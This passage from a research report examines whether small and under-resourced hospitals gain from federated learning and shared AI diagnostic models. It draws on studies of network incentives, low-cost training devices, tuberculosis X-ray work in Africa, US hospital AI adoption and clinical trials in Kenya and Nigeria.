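The researchers also hid some of the test patients' features at the participating facilities. The modular model's relative advantage over the ordinary federated model grew from 4% with nothing extra hidden to 22% with 70% hidden, at which point the ordinary model did worse on average than the local ones. A receiving hospital therefore needs a model that can handle its missing tests. All 92 outside facilities had the advantage of using the same decision-support software, so they recorded visits in similar ways.

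### Why would large hospitals keep contributing?

In the example of ten hospitals with 25 cases each, every member has an error of 0.94 with the joint estimate and 0.40 alone. The members would therefore rather leave the network, even though it helps the smallest hospitals.

*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) studies which networks stay intact when hospitals can leave freely. In one example, with the same μ and σ², two small hospitals have five cases each and a large one has 25. The table gives each hospital's expected error under federated averaging.

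| Who trains together | Small hospital A | Small hospital B | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B and the large hospital | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large hospital would like to train with one small hospital, but each small hospital does better with the other small one. The only stable outcome is that the two small hospitals train together and the large one stays out. If all three have 25 cases, each prefers to work alone.

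With personal weights, every hospital does best in the full network in an example with three hospitals of 30 cases and one of 300. The small hospitals' error falls by 19%, from 0.333 to 0.269, but the large one's falls by only about 2%, from 0.0333 to 0.0325. The large hospital's gain might not justify the staff time and computing that joining takes.

If a large hospital leaves, the others can lose a lot of accuracy. In Malkani's skin-image data, one centre held 53.4% of the training images. Without it, the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging at the remaining centres fell by 15.9 points. In the heart disease data, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points without Cleveland, the largest of the four hospitals.

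Kazlouski and colleagues suggest that a fixed group of large hospitals could maintain a shared model and give or sell it to small hospitals, while using their own models for their own patients. The large hospitals would lose no accuracy, but they would still need a reason to do the work. One possible reason is that jointly trained models work better on other hospitals' patients, where their AUC was 0.041 higher on average than that of local models.

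### Rewards for contributing

Theorists mostly treat free-riding as a problem to prevent. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) show that if everyone gets the same model whatever they contribute, free-riding can wipe out the benefits of sharing. They propose "accuracy shaping", which involves no payments but makes the quality of the model each member receives depend on how much data that member contributes.

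Giving members better models for contributing more data would work badly for small hospitals. Under the rule in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023), a member that contributes too little gets a model only as accurate as one it could have trained itself. The five hospitals in the heart surgery study that could not train a local model would get nothing useful. The rule assumes that members choose how much data to collect, but a rural hospital's data is limited by how many patients it has.

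Payment may suit small hospitals better than digital tokens. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes paying each member what its data cost to produce. If someone funds these payments, they could cover a district hospital's cost of confirming diagnoses. *Integration of Federated Learning and Blockchain in Health Care* describes a token scheme that scores members on the accuracy of their local models, the diversity of their data and their compliance with the rules. Scoring local accuracy would favour hospitals with many cases.

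*Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) recommends giving members access in proportion to what they contribute, but says that small hospitals should not be at a systematic disadvantage. A network could do both only if it measured contributions relative to a hospital's size.

Cosmos, Epic's database of its customers' records, is the largest working example of access in return for data. It covers 1,800 hospitals and 41,000 clinics, according to Medscape Medical News' *Inside Epic's Rapid Fire Research Machine* (2025). Members must use Epic's software, contribute all their data and agree not to sell access.

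The benefits of membership are mainly useful for research. UC Davis Health tells its researchers on its *Epic Cosmos* page that they can query the records of more than 300 million patients, for research only. Advocate Health (2026) also gave research as a main reason for joining. A 25-bed hospital with no researchers would gain little from research access. However, Epic's *Overview of Cosmos* (2023) describes a tool for ordinary care that draws on Cosmos to help doctors choose a medicine or decide whether to operate.

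### Other sources of a finished model

A hospital can get a finished model without a federated network. The cheapest source is a published formula, such as ADNEX for ovarian masses. In the prostate cancer study, an existing risk calculator was only marginally worse than the other options, although its developers had designed it to find more serious cancers.

| Source | What the hospital can adjust | Main difficulty for a small hospital |
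|---|---|---|
| Published formula | Everything, including the coefficients | Recording the exact features |
| Record-software vendor | Depends on the product | Already having the vendor's software |
| Commercial imaging tool | Often only the threshold | Images unlike those used in training |
| General-purpose language model | The instructions and the information it receives | No ready-made threshold, and missing tests |

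Vendors of medical-record software can train on far more patients than most hospital networks. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a model built on Cosmos, which held records from 310 healthcare organisations in August 2025. Vendors increasingly let hospitals retrain models on their own patients, but Cao and colleagues warn that this can produce a worse model when a hospital has few cases. A small hospital may do better to keep the vendor's model unchanged and adjust only the probabilities it produces.

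The simulation with degraded retinal photographs suggested that an imaging model trained only on good images can fail on poor ones. A buyer should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on any images from hospitals with similar machines and staff.

Language models need no local training, and they are becoming easier to use with hospital records. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports on a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic's software. But a language model typically returns a list of likely diagnoses without a well-calibrated probability for each, so the hospital still has to decide when an answer justifies a referral.

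### What the hospital must still do itself

Wherever the model comes from, the hospital should check it on its own patients, adjust the probabilities and choose a threshold. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%, but 20% of the hospital's patients are ill. The actual odds of illness are 1 to 4, compared with predicted odds of 1 to 9, so the hospital can roughly correct the model by multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 2.25. This raises a predicted risk of 30% to 49%.

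Testing a finished model on local patients takes fewer cases than training one, but still a fair number. With 200 patients, 40 of them ill, the hospital would know its rate of illness to within about 5.5 percentage points. If the model flagged 32 of the 40, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, plus or minus 12 points. A district hospital that sees 30 women with ovarian masses a year would need almost seven years to collect 200 cases. Neighbouring hospitals with similar patients could combine their results and reach that number sooner.

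The alert threshold depends partly on staffing. When a disease is rare, as sepsis was at the critical access hospitals, most alerts are false, so a hospital with few nurses may prefer to flag fewer patients even though it will miss more cases.

Checking the model also requires confirmed diagnoses. A hospital without a pathologist can get them only from the hospitals it refers patients to. Once it has collected them, it has done much of the work needed to contribute to a network, though it still needs the computing, the agreements and the privacy protection.

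### What the hospital gives up

A hospital that only receives the finished model can't influence which features and diagnoses it covers, so the model may rely on a blood test that the hospital can't run. The hospital also depends on others to keep the model up to date. If too many large hospitals leave the network, the shared model could deteriorate, as Kazlouski and colleagues point out, and a hospital that rarely checks its results might not notice. However, a hospital that only receives the model doesn't send out parameters that could reveal something about its patients.

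Joining doesn't guarantee any influence, though. When Malkani combined the skin-image models with a median weighted by number of images, the centre with 53.4% of the images determined the result. The other five centres lost at most 0.7 points by leaving, because their images had barely affected the model. A small hospital would probably gain more from a vote on which features the model uses.

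## Which hospitals can take part in practice?

Mostly large hospitals can take part, along with small ones that belong to a large hospital system. The computers can be cheap, and British hospital groups have taken part in federated learning on devices that cost less than £100 each. Small hospitals are more likely to lack a person who can extract the records and convert them to the network's format, or an internet connection that stays up for hours. In the United States, independent hospitals use predictive AI much less than hospitals in a system, and those that use it check it less often. A $50 billion American programme for rural health could pay for some of what these hospitals lack, but states don't have to publish how they spend the money.

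### What a hospital needs

Joining a network takes more than using its finished model, as the table shows.

| Requirement | To help train a model | To use a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Digital records | Features and confirmed diagnoses of many past patients | Features of the current patient, which a doctor can type in if there are only a few |
| Mapped data | Every feature under the same name and in the same unit as at the other hospitals | The same, for the features the model uses |
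| Computing | A computer that can train the model | Often an ordinary computer |
| Connection | A link to the network's server during training | Little or none, if the model runs at the hospital |
| Staff | Someone to extract records, install software and fix faults | Someone to test the model and choose a threshold |
| Agreements | Approval to use the records, security clearance and terms with the other members | Usually a licence and a local safety review |

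Most of these costs barely depend on how many patients a hospital has. Suppose joining takes any hospital 30 working days (240 hours) of staff time. A teaching hospital with 900 cases then spends 16 minutes per case, and a district hospital with 100 cases spends nearly two and a half hours. This is another reason for a small hospital to use the finished model instead of joining.

Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, looked at which of these requirements cause trouble in rural areas. They found only 26 studies published from 2010 to April 2025, 14 on predictive models and 12 on databases or other infrastructure. Half mentioned a lack of reliable data or too few patients. Eight mentioned a lack of data science expertise, seven a lack of technical infrastructure, and seven poor data quality or records that did not match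 between sites. Only two mentioned governance. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they are a rough guide to how much each problem matters.

Only four of the 14 studies of predictive models included any work on putting a model into use, and two examined its introduction in detail. Both reported that a lack of money and technical resources made it harder for staff to adopt the tool. None of the 26 studies tested generative AI (models that produce text or images), and none used federated learning.

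### Federated learning on a £45 computer

Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*, tried to remove the need for an expert at each hospital. They sent four British hospital groups a Raspberry Pi, a £45 to £85 computer about the size of a bank card, with the software already installed. The aim was to train the same kind of COVID-19 model as the British one tested in Vietnam, using vital signs and routine blood tests.

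Each hospital's part had four steps:

1. Staff extracted the records the researchers had specified and removed identifying details.
2. They loaded the records onto the device.
3. The device trained the model on those records and exchanged parameters with a central server, 150 times in all.
4. When the study ended, staff destroyed the device's memory card.

Each training round took about 30 seconds for the larger of the two models, so the full training took little more than an hour of computing.

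Three of the groups, in Oxford, Birmingham and Portsmouth, trained the model, while the fourth, in Bedfordshire, only tested it. The table shows AUCs for patients admitted later, during the second wave of the pandemic.

| Hospital group | Local logistic regression | Local neural network | Federated neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.685 | 0.574 | 0.872 |
| Portsmouth | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.876 |
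| Bedfordshire | – | – | 0.917 |

Soltan and colleagues emphasise the neural network's improvement in AUC, which was about 0.30 at Oxford and 0.25 at Portsmouth. But the local neural networks are a weak baseline because they performed worse than a much simpler local model. Compared with that simpler model, the gains were 0.19 and 0.15, which are still large. Bedfordshire had the highest AUC although it contributed nothing to training, so it is another hospital that did well by receiving the finished model.

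Even with the cheap device, hospitals needed staff who could extract records, and the researchers had to give them a data dictionary so that names and units would match. Network security teams changed firewall settings where necessary. Finding the right technical and legal contacts at each hospital was difficult, and in Portsmouth the researchers showed the security team examples of the messages the device would send. NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Researchers develop easy-to-deploy federated learning system that safeguards patient data* (2024) quotes Soltan as saying that the researchers did as much of the set-up as possible before the devices arrived. This moved that work to a university that had the staff and grants to do it.

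These were also large hospital groups in a country where hospitals routinely employ people to process data. Portsmouth alone supplied records of about 48,000 patients. A small computer was enough because the model was small and used only numbers. Training a model on X-rays or tissue images takes far more computing power.

### Eight sites in Africa

Fabila, Garrucho and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning in low-resource settings*, worked with eight low-resource centres, each in a different country in sub-Saharan Africa, to train a model to recognise tuberculosis on chest X-rays.

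| Country | Source of the images | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Medical research institute | 1,726 |
| Uganda | Two hospitals | 507 |
| Ghana | Public collection from other countries | 250 |
| The Gambia | Public collection from other countries | 250 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | University | 211 |
| Mozambique | Research foundation | 205 |
| Ethiopia | University medical centre | 133 |
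| Senegal | University | 98 |

The Ghanaian and Gambian centres had no past images available for training. They could still test the software, using parts of a public collection that researchers in Qatar, Bangladesh and Malaysia had put together. The other six centres are mostly universities and research institutes. A district hospital in the same countries would probably find it harder to take part.

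Fabila and colleagues first used the public collection to estimate that a site needs about 600 images to train a good model alone. Only Nigeria had that many. Each site then trained a local model with 100 passes through its own images. The sites trained the joint model over 20 federated rounds, with ten passes at each site per round.

Most of the local models were useless. Those from Ethiopia and Uganda, where most of the X-rays showed tuberculosis, flagged everyone, and most of the others flagged almost nobody. The Nigerian model did well on Nigerian images, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. On images from Mozambique, these fell to 67% and 26%, so it flagged about three quarters of the people without tuberculosis. Fabila and colleagues report that the federated model did better than the local ones across the sites, and that the poor quality of the Ugandan images did not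 noticeably harm it.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because the researchers kept only a tenth of each site's images for testing, about ten in Senegal and 13 in Ethiopia. The joint model also trained for 200 passes through each site's images, twice as many as the local models. Giving more weight to the rarer answer during training, a standard remedy, might have stopped some local models from giving everyone the same result. The study is better evidence of what happens when such sites try to work together than of how much they gain.

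Connections failed often. The software, an open-source system called Flower, needs the link between site and server to stay open throughout, including the hours when the sites are training, and a site that dropped out could not always reconnect and carry on. The amount of data was probably a smaller problem. The type of neural network they used has about 24 million parameters, which take up roughly 94 megabytes. Over a slow connection of 2 megabits per second, sending them takes about six minutes each way per round, or a little over four hours for all 20 rounds. A method with a single exchange, like the stacking that Cao and colleagues used for heart surgery, would suit these sites better.

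Staffing was the other main obstacle. Hospital IT teams could run administrative systems but had usually never installed machine learning software. Fabila and colleagues doubt that courses would solve this, because trained people leave and those who stay have other work. They recommend simple screens and ready-made packages, much like the British devices. Some institutions were reluctant to share even the model's parameters because they feared losing control of their data. They had some reason to be cautious, since Flower had no built-in way to verify who was connecting.

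### Which American hospitals use AI?

Few hospitals belong to a federated network, but many use AI that someone else trained. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey. Of these hospitals, 81% used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI, and 69% used predictive AI, such as a model that estimates the risk of sepsis.

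Much of this AI has little to do with diagnosis. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Hospitals also used AI to help interpret medical images (55%) and to schedule appointments (53%).

The table shows how much more or less likely a hospital was to use AI than one that was similar in the other characteristics the researchers recorded.

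| Characteristic | Predictive AI, percentage points | Generative AI, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a hospital system | +24.4 | +16.3 |
| Uses Epic's record software | +21.0 | +20.2 |
| Has 400 or more beds, compared with under 100 | +13.8 | +8.6 |
| Has an operating margin in the top fifth | +12.9 | +10.6 |
| Is in one of the most deprived fifth of areas | −6.0 | −5.5 |
| Is a critical access hospital | −8.2 | −3.1 |

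The figure for critical access hospitals looks small because these hospitals are usually small and often independent, disadvantages that the table counts in other rows. Without the table's adjustments, the difference is about three times as large. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of critical access hospitals had predictive models in their record software in 2023 and 2024, compared with 82% of other hospitals. The difference was larger between independent hospitals (40%) and those in a system (88%). Joining a system might not bring the full benefit, because systems may prefer to take over hospitals that are already well run.

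For generative AI, the 3.1-point difference between critical access hospitals and others could easily be due to chance. Richwine and colleagues see it as a possible sign that the divide is narrowing, which is plausible because software that drafts notes doesn't need well-organised records. But the estimate is also compatible with a difference of nearly eight points, and they found that most patterns did not differ significantly between the two kinds of AI.

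Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their record software in 2024. The comparable figure a year later was 61%. Adoption in 2024 varied widely by software supplier. Of the hospitals that used Epic, 49% had generative AI in their records, compared with 3% of those that used CPSI/Evident, which sells mainly to small hospitals.

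Among hospitals that use predictive models, those in a hospital system are also 43 percentage points more likely to have built or adapted one themselves. Hospitals need the same skills to take part in model training.

### Who checks the models?

The American Hospital Association asked hospitals that use predictive AI whether they had tested their models on local data for accuracy and for bias, meaning more errors for some groups of patients than for others. The table shows the share that had tested all or most of their models.

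| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 63% | 74% | 45% | 60% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| In a system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |

Huang, Lyu and colleagues report that the share of all hospitals testing for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 45% to 57%. Nearly all of the increase was at better-resourced hospitals. Testing for accuracy did not increase at critical access hospitals, and it fell by three percentage points at independent hospitals, though that drop could be due to chance.

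Independent hospitals are less likely than hospitals in a system to use predictive AI, and those that use it are less likely to test most of their models for accuracy. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in their record software, and 41% of those tested most of their models. So about 15% of independent hospitals did both, compared with about 65% of hospitals in a system.

However, the figures for system hospitals may be too favourable, because the survey question counts tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A 25-bed hospital could report that its models had passed a local test even if all the test patients were at the system's academic centre 100 miles away. The same threshold can produce far more false alarms per case at a critical access hospital, as happened with the sepsis models.

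Everson and colleagues add a third check, monitoring a model after doctors start to use it. About a third of the hospitals with predictive AI did none of the three for most of their models, and 47% did all three. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did one. This may be because careful hospitals take longer to adopt it.

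### Who belongs to the large networks?

Membership figures are a poor guide to small hospitals' participation. When a hospital system joins a network, its small hospitals may join with it, but researchers often count the whole system as one member, as happened with a 12-hospital system in Minnesota in a study of chest X-rays. Counting members would miss these small hospitals, while counting hospitals would make it look as if many small ones had joined on their own.

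Only Epic's customers can join its database, Cosmos, so the 47% of hospitals that used other software in the 2025 survey can't take part.

Research networks mostly recruit academic hospitals, which supplied 98% of the cases in the American heart surgery study. The clearest exception is the project in Tanzania and Rwanda, whose health facilities are far smaller. They all already used the same decision-support software, so nobody had to convert 92 sets of records to a common format. A health ministry that gives its clinics the same software does most of the preparation for a network, even if it isn't planning one.

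### Public money in the United States and China

The Rural Health Transformation Program is the largest American attempt to pay for what rural hospitals lack. According to KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2026), a 2025 budget law created the programme, which gives states $50 billion in grants over five years. The same law reduces spending on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Brown and Davis cite research projecting that those cuts will close more rural hospitals, so some hospitals might get AI through the grants but lose their income because of the Medicaid cuts.

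If even 1% of the programme's average annual funding went to the country's 1,388 critical access hospitals, each would receive about $72,000, perhaps enough for a part-time data specialist or a share of one who serves several hospitals. Someone has to retest models as patients and software change, though, so the funding would need to continue after the five-year programme ends.

Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that states are already spending some of their Rural Health Transformation Program money on AI, and that there is little evidence it improves rural care. It is hard to find out how much they have spent because states don't have to publish the progress reports they must send to the federal government, as Zionts (2026) explains in *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups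 Say*.

States have also had trouble planning. Federal officials control where and how the money goes and can demand it back (Tribble and Zionts, 2026, *Backed by Threat of Clawbacks, Feds Wield Tight Grip*). In early November 2026, states had begun to spend their first-year shares but did not know how much they would get in the second year, because the government had delayed the decision (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, 2026, *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America’s Health*). A state that doesn't know its future funding can more easily make a one-off software purchase than hire people.

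China is relying more on organisation. In a county medical alliance, a county hospital and the township health centres around it are managed together, and they often share staff and a service for reading scans. In 2023 guidance, the government aimed to have these alliances in more than 90% of counties by the end of 2025. Like a hospital system supporting a critical access hospital, an alliance could give a township health centre shared software, a common way of recording results and a team that can check a model.

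This would help with common tests that the county hospital can run. It would help less with patients who need a city hospital, because an alliance normally stops at the county border, and very few Chinese hospitals have record systems advanced enough to share data across a region.

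## Are patients at under-resourced hospitals diagnosed better as a result?

Sometimes they are, but a more accurate model doesn't guarantee it. Staff have to notice the model's alert, believe it, confirm it with a test and find a treatment the patient can reach, and small hospitals can fail at any of these steps. In trials at clinics in Kenya and Nigeria, AI advice improved clinicians' notes. But the Kenyan patients did not clearly recover more often, and the Nigerian health workers' diagnoses came no closer to a doctor's. Some American and Korean hospitals had fewer deaths after they introduced AI tools, though other changes may explain part of the drop.

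### From alert to treatment

Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinician in Kenya whose notes an AI tool checks as she types. An alert made her look again at a child who, she says, "would have just gone home". The alert helped because she believed it and could refer him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medicine.

Suppose 100 patients at a district hospital have a disease that their doctors would miss without an alert. The hospital's model flags 60 of them. Doctors see and believe half of the alerts, the hospital can test 60% of those patients, and two thirds of the patients with a confirmed diagnosis get treatment. The table shows what happens if the hospital gets a better model, can test 90% of patients, or both.

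| Change | Flagged | Alert seen and believed | Diagnosis confirmed | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Better model | 80 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| More testing | 60 | 30 | 27 | 18 |
| Both | 80 | 40 | 36 | 24 |

The better model flags 20 more patients, but only four more get treatment. More testing alone gets six more treated. Doing both gets 12 more treated, because a better model helps more patients when the hospital can follow up on its alerts.

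Alerts can fail if nobody sees them, as when a hospital keeps its records on paper. AI can also speed up detection. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a system that moved scans with a suspected blood clot in the lungs to the front of the queue. The time to detection fell from more than five days to under an hour and a half, and the share of missed cases fell from 44.8% to 2.6%. A hospital that has no radiologist or sends its scans elsewhere would see these gains only if the outside radiologists used such a system.

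Doctors also need a reason to act on an alert. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) argues that early warnings may not improve care unless they give doctors new and useful information. *Bending the patient safety curve* describes a test of a sepsis model that a record-software company had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged the other 843, but doctors had been slow to give antibiotics to only about 180 of them. For the rest, the alert came too late to matter or repeated what doctors already suspected.

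A small hospital with few specialists may have more patients whose illness nobody has suspected, so a correct alert could help more there. But its staff have less reason to trust the alert, because critical access and independent hospitals are less likely to have tested their models.

An alert also helps patients only if staff respond to it. *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, an older review, describes a study in which alerts about patients who were getting worse reduced neither deaths nor time in hospital when staff received only the alerts.

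### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

Njeri's tool, AI Consult, was tested in one of the largest trials of a language model in ordinary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran the trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by Penda Health, a private company. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. As an officer typed, the language model GPT-4o checked the notes and raised an alert if it found a likely mistake.

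The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups had a different mix of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. If treatment fails more often there for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is.

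Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused, so patients may have gained nothing. The language model cost four cents per patient, or about $8 per failure prevented if the estimate is right. Spending on antibiotics also fell by 15 cents per patient. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions, which are rare in primary care.

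Many patients in both groups dropped out between a finding and its follow-up, as the table shows.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adults identified as at risk of diabetes | 1,578 | 1,447 |
| Of these, tested for diabetes | 92 (5.8%) | 74 (5.1%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 153 | 132 |
| Of these, started treatment | 36 (24%) | 23 (17%) |

The differences between the two groups in testing and treatment could easily be due to chance. Some people with high blood pressure may also have started treatment later, since clinicians often check the reading at a second visit. Even so, a tool that found more people at risk of diabetes would have achieved little, because officers tested only one in 18 people at risk.

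Officers often didn't follow good advice either. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 cases.

The tool's clearest benefit was in the notes. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this kind of result in its headline. The result is encouraging, but a better note doesn't always mean the patient received better care.

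The trial also provides little evidence about the poorest clinics. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 sites and varied little between them, so no type of clinic clearly gained most. All 16 had electronic records, regular audits and feedback from colleagues. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources might benefit more because they have more mistakes to correct. That is plausible for mistakes that an officer can fix alone, such as a wrong dose. The gain could just as well be smaller where the problem is a missing test or a specialist who is a day's journey away.

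GPT-4o is also a general-purpose model that has since been overtaken, so the results don't show how a newer model, or one trained by a network of hospitals, would have performed.

### Do better notes mean better diagnoses?

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, checked the advice against the patients themselves. They worked at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with community health workers who have a three-year diploma. Each of 660 visits went as follows:

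1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote down a diagnosis and a treatment plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A doctor examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.
5. The doctor compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one had AI help.

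Health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of visits and the prescription in 54%. They reported that the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors saw almost no improvement. They thought 43% of the original plans missed a diagnosis, and the AI advice did not change that share. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell slightly, from 38% to 36%. The share that the doctors expected to do the most harm fell by about one percentage point, which could be chance.

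(These figures cover the 491 visits after the researchers fixed a software error that had always shown the doctors the original plan first.)

The laboratory results also show little improvement in diagnosis.

| Share of patients | Health worker alone | Health worker with AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria test ordered, no malaria | 52.2% | 48.3% | 22.4% |
| Urinary infection test ordered, no infection | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.1% |
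| Anaemia test ordered, no anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| Urinary infection, no test ordered | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Anaemia, no test ordered | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

With AI advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for people without malaria, which saves money. But they ordered more of the other two tests, and the extra tests found almost no additional illness. About 10.9% of patients had anaemia, and health workers missed roughly nine in ten of these cases with or without AI, as did the doctors.

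The health workers checked the language model's advice but didn't filter out the bad recommendations. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. In Kenya, officers often ignored advice that experts thought was good. Both results suggest that clinicians with little training can't easily tell when to trust a model, although they need its help most.

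Part of the problem was that the model lacked information. Its advice improved when the researchers added the symptoms the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. A model that only comments on a finished note can't prompt the health worker to check for a symptom they didn't notice.

Abaluck and colleagues also had more highly trained doctors from a university and a teaching hospital review the notes of 59 patients without seeing the patients. The reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. The doctors who had examined the same patients found no significant improvement. The researchers chose patients whose plans seemed most harmful or had changed most, so the percentages don't apply to all patients. But the disagreement matters for other trials in which experts judged the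 quality of diagnoses from notes, including the Kenyan one.

The reviewers could still be right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI tended to recommend more treatment. Better-trained doctors may better understand the long-term danger. Or the doctors on site may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the medicine.

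This test of advice was somewhat artificial because health workers knew that a doctor would see every patient. They would have referred 77% of patients to a doctor anyway. Results might differ at a rural clinic with no doctor to refer to.

### Hospitals where deaths fell

Some studies of AI tools at hospitals outside the big academic centres report much larger benefits. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* reviews a 2022 trial in which 16 American community hospitals, divided into groups, started using a pneumonia tool at different times. The tool uses the patient's electronic record to help doctors diagnose pneumonia, judge its severity, order tests and choose antibiotics. Among 6,848 patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower after a hospital introduced the tool, and the drop was consistent across the groups.

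The changes in treatment were much smaller. The share of patients who got the recommended antibiotics rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and the first dose came eight minutes sooner. If better antibiotics alone explained the fall in deaths, the 6.7% of patients whose treatment changed would have to account for nearly two fifths of all deaths. Either other parts of the tool must have helped too, such as its advice on which patients to admit, or the hospitals improved for other reasons during the same period. Doctors used the tool for only 67% of eligible patients.

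*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* studied secondary hospitals in South Korea, which also introduced their system in stages. The system warns staff when a patient on an ordinary ward may be at risk of cardiac arrest. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 9.8% of patients died under standard care and 6.7% with the system. The death rate was about a third lower with the system, or 22% lower after adjusting for differences between the patients.

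Earlier treatment may explain the fall in deaths. Among patients with alerts, intensive treatment began about 16 hours sooner and stronger antibiotics about 2.6 hours sooner, but both differences could be due to chance. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that deaths fell than of how the alerts caused the fall.

NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes eleven hospitals in one American system that used Epic's deterioration score, which estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to get much worse. When a patient reached the highest risk category, an alert went to a rapid response team, whose staff go straight to the bedside. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

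These results are encouraging for mid-sized hospitals, but a critical access hospital may have one doctor in the building at night and no separate team to call. It could send the alert to that doctor or to a nurse at a partner hospital, but the studies tested neither option. None of the three studies compares small hospitals with large ones, so they don't show which gained more.

### Counties with and without AI

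*AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* found that, across the United States, counties where hospitals used more AI had fewer deaths among older people, including fewer from pneumonia and heart failure. It also found fewer readmissions, though not every association was favourable. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a study of 70 official quality measures from 2022 to 2025 that had a similar result for pneumonia deaths. But that study found worse trends at hospitals with AI for readmissions and for following the rules on sepsis treatment.

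Such studies can't show that AI caused the differences, because hospitals with AI are usually richer and more often belong to a hospital system. Suppose AI has no effect. Among 100 rich counties, 80 have AI at their hospitals and 4% of patients die. Among 100 poor counties, 20 have AI and 6% die. The average death rate is 4.4% in counties with AI and 5.6% in those without it.

Researchers can adjust for income, but not for everything that makes a hospital good, such as careful managers. Bias can also make a model look harmful, since a hospital may buy a sepsis model because its record on sepsis is poor.

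*The great equalizer?* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, compared all 3,143 American counties, adjusting for income, behaviour and other factors. Premature deaths were lower where hospitals used AI to automate routine tasks, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. They were also lower where hospitals used robots. Automating paperwork might free doctors' time, but a large effect on deaths seems unlikely, so hospitals with this technology probably differ in other ways too.

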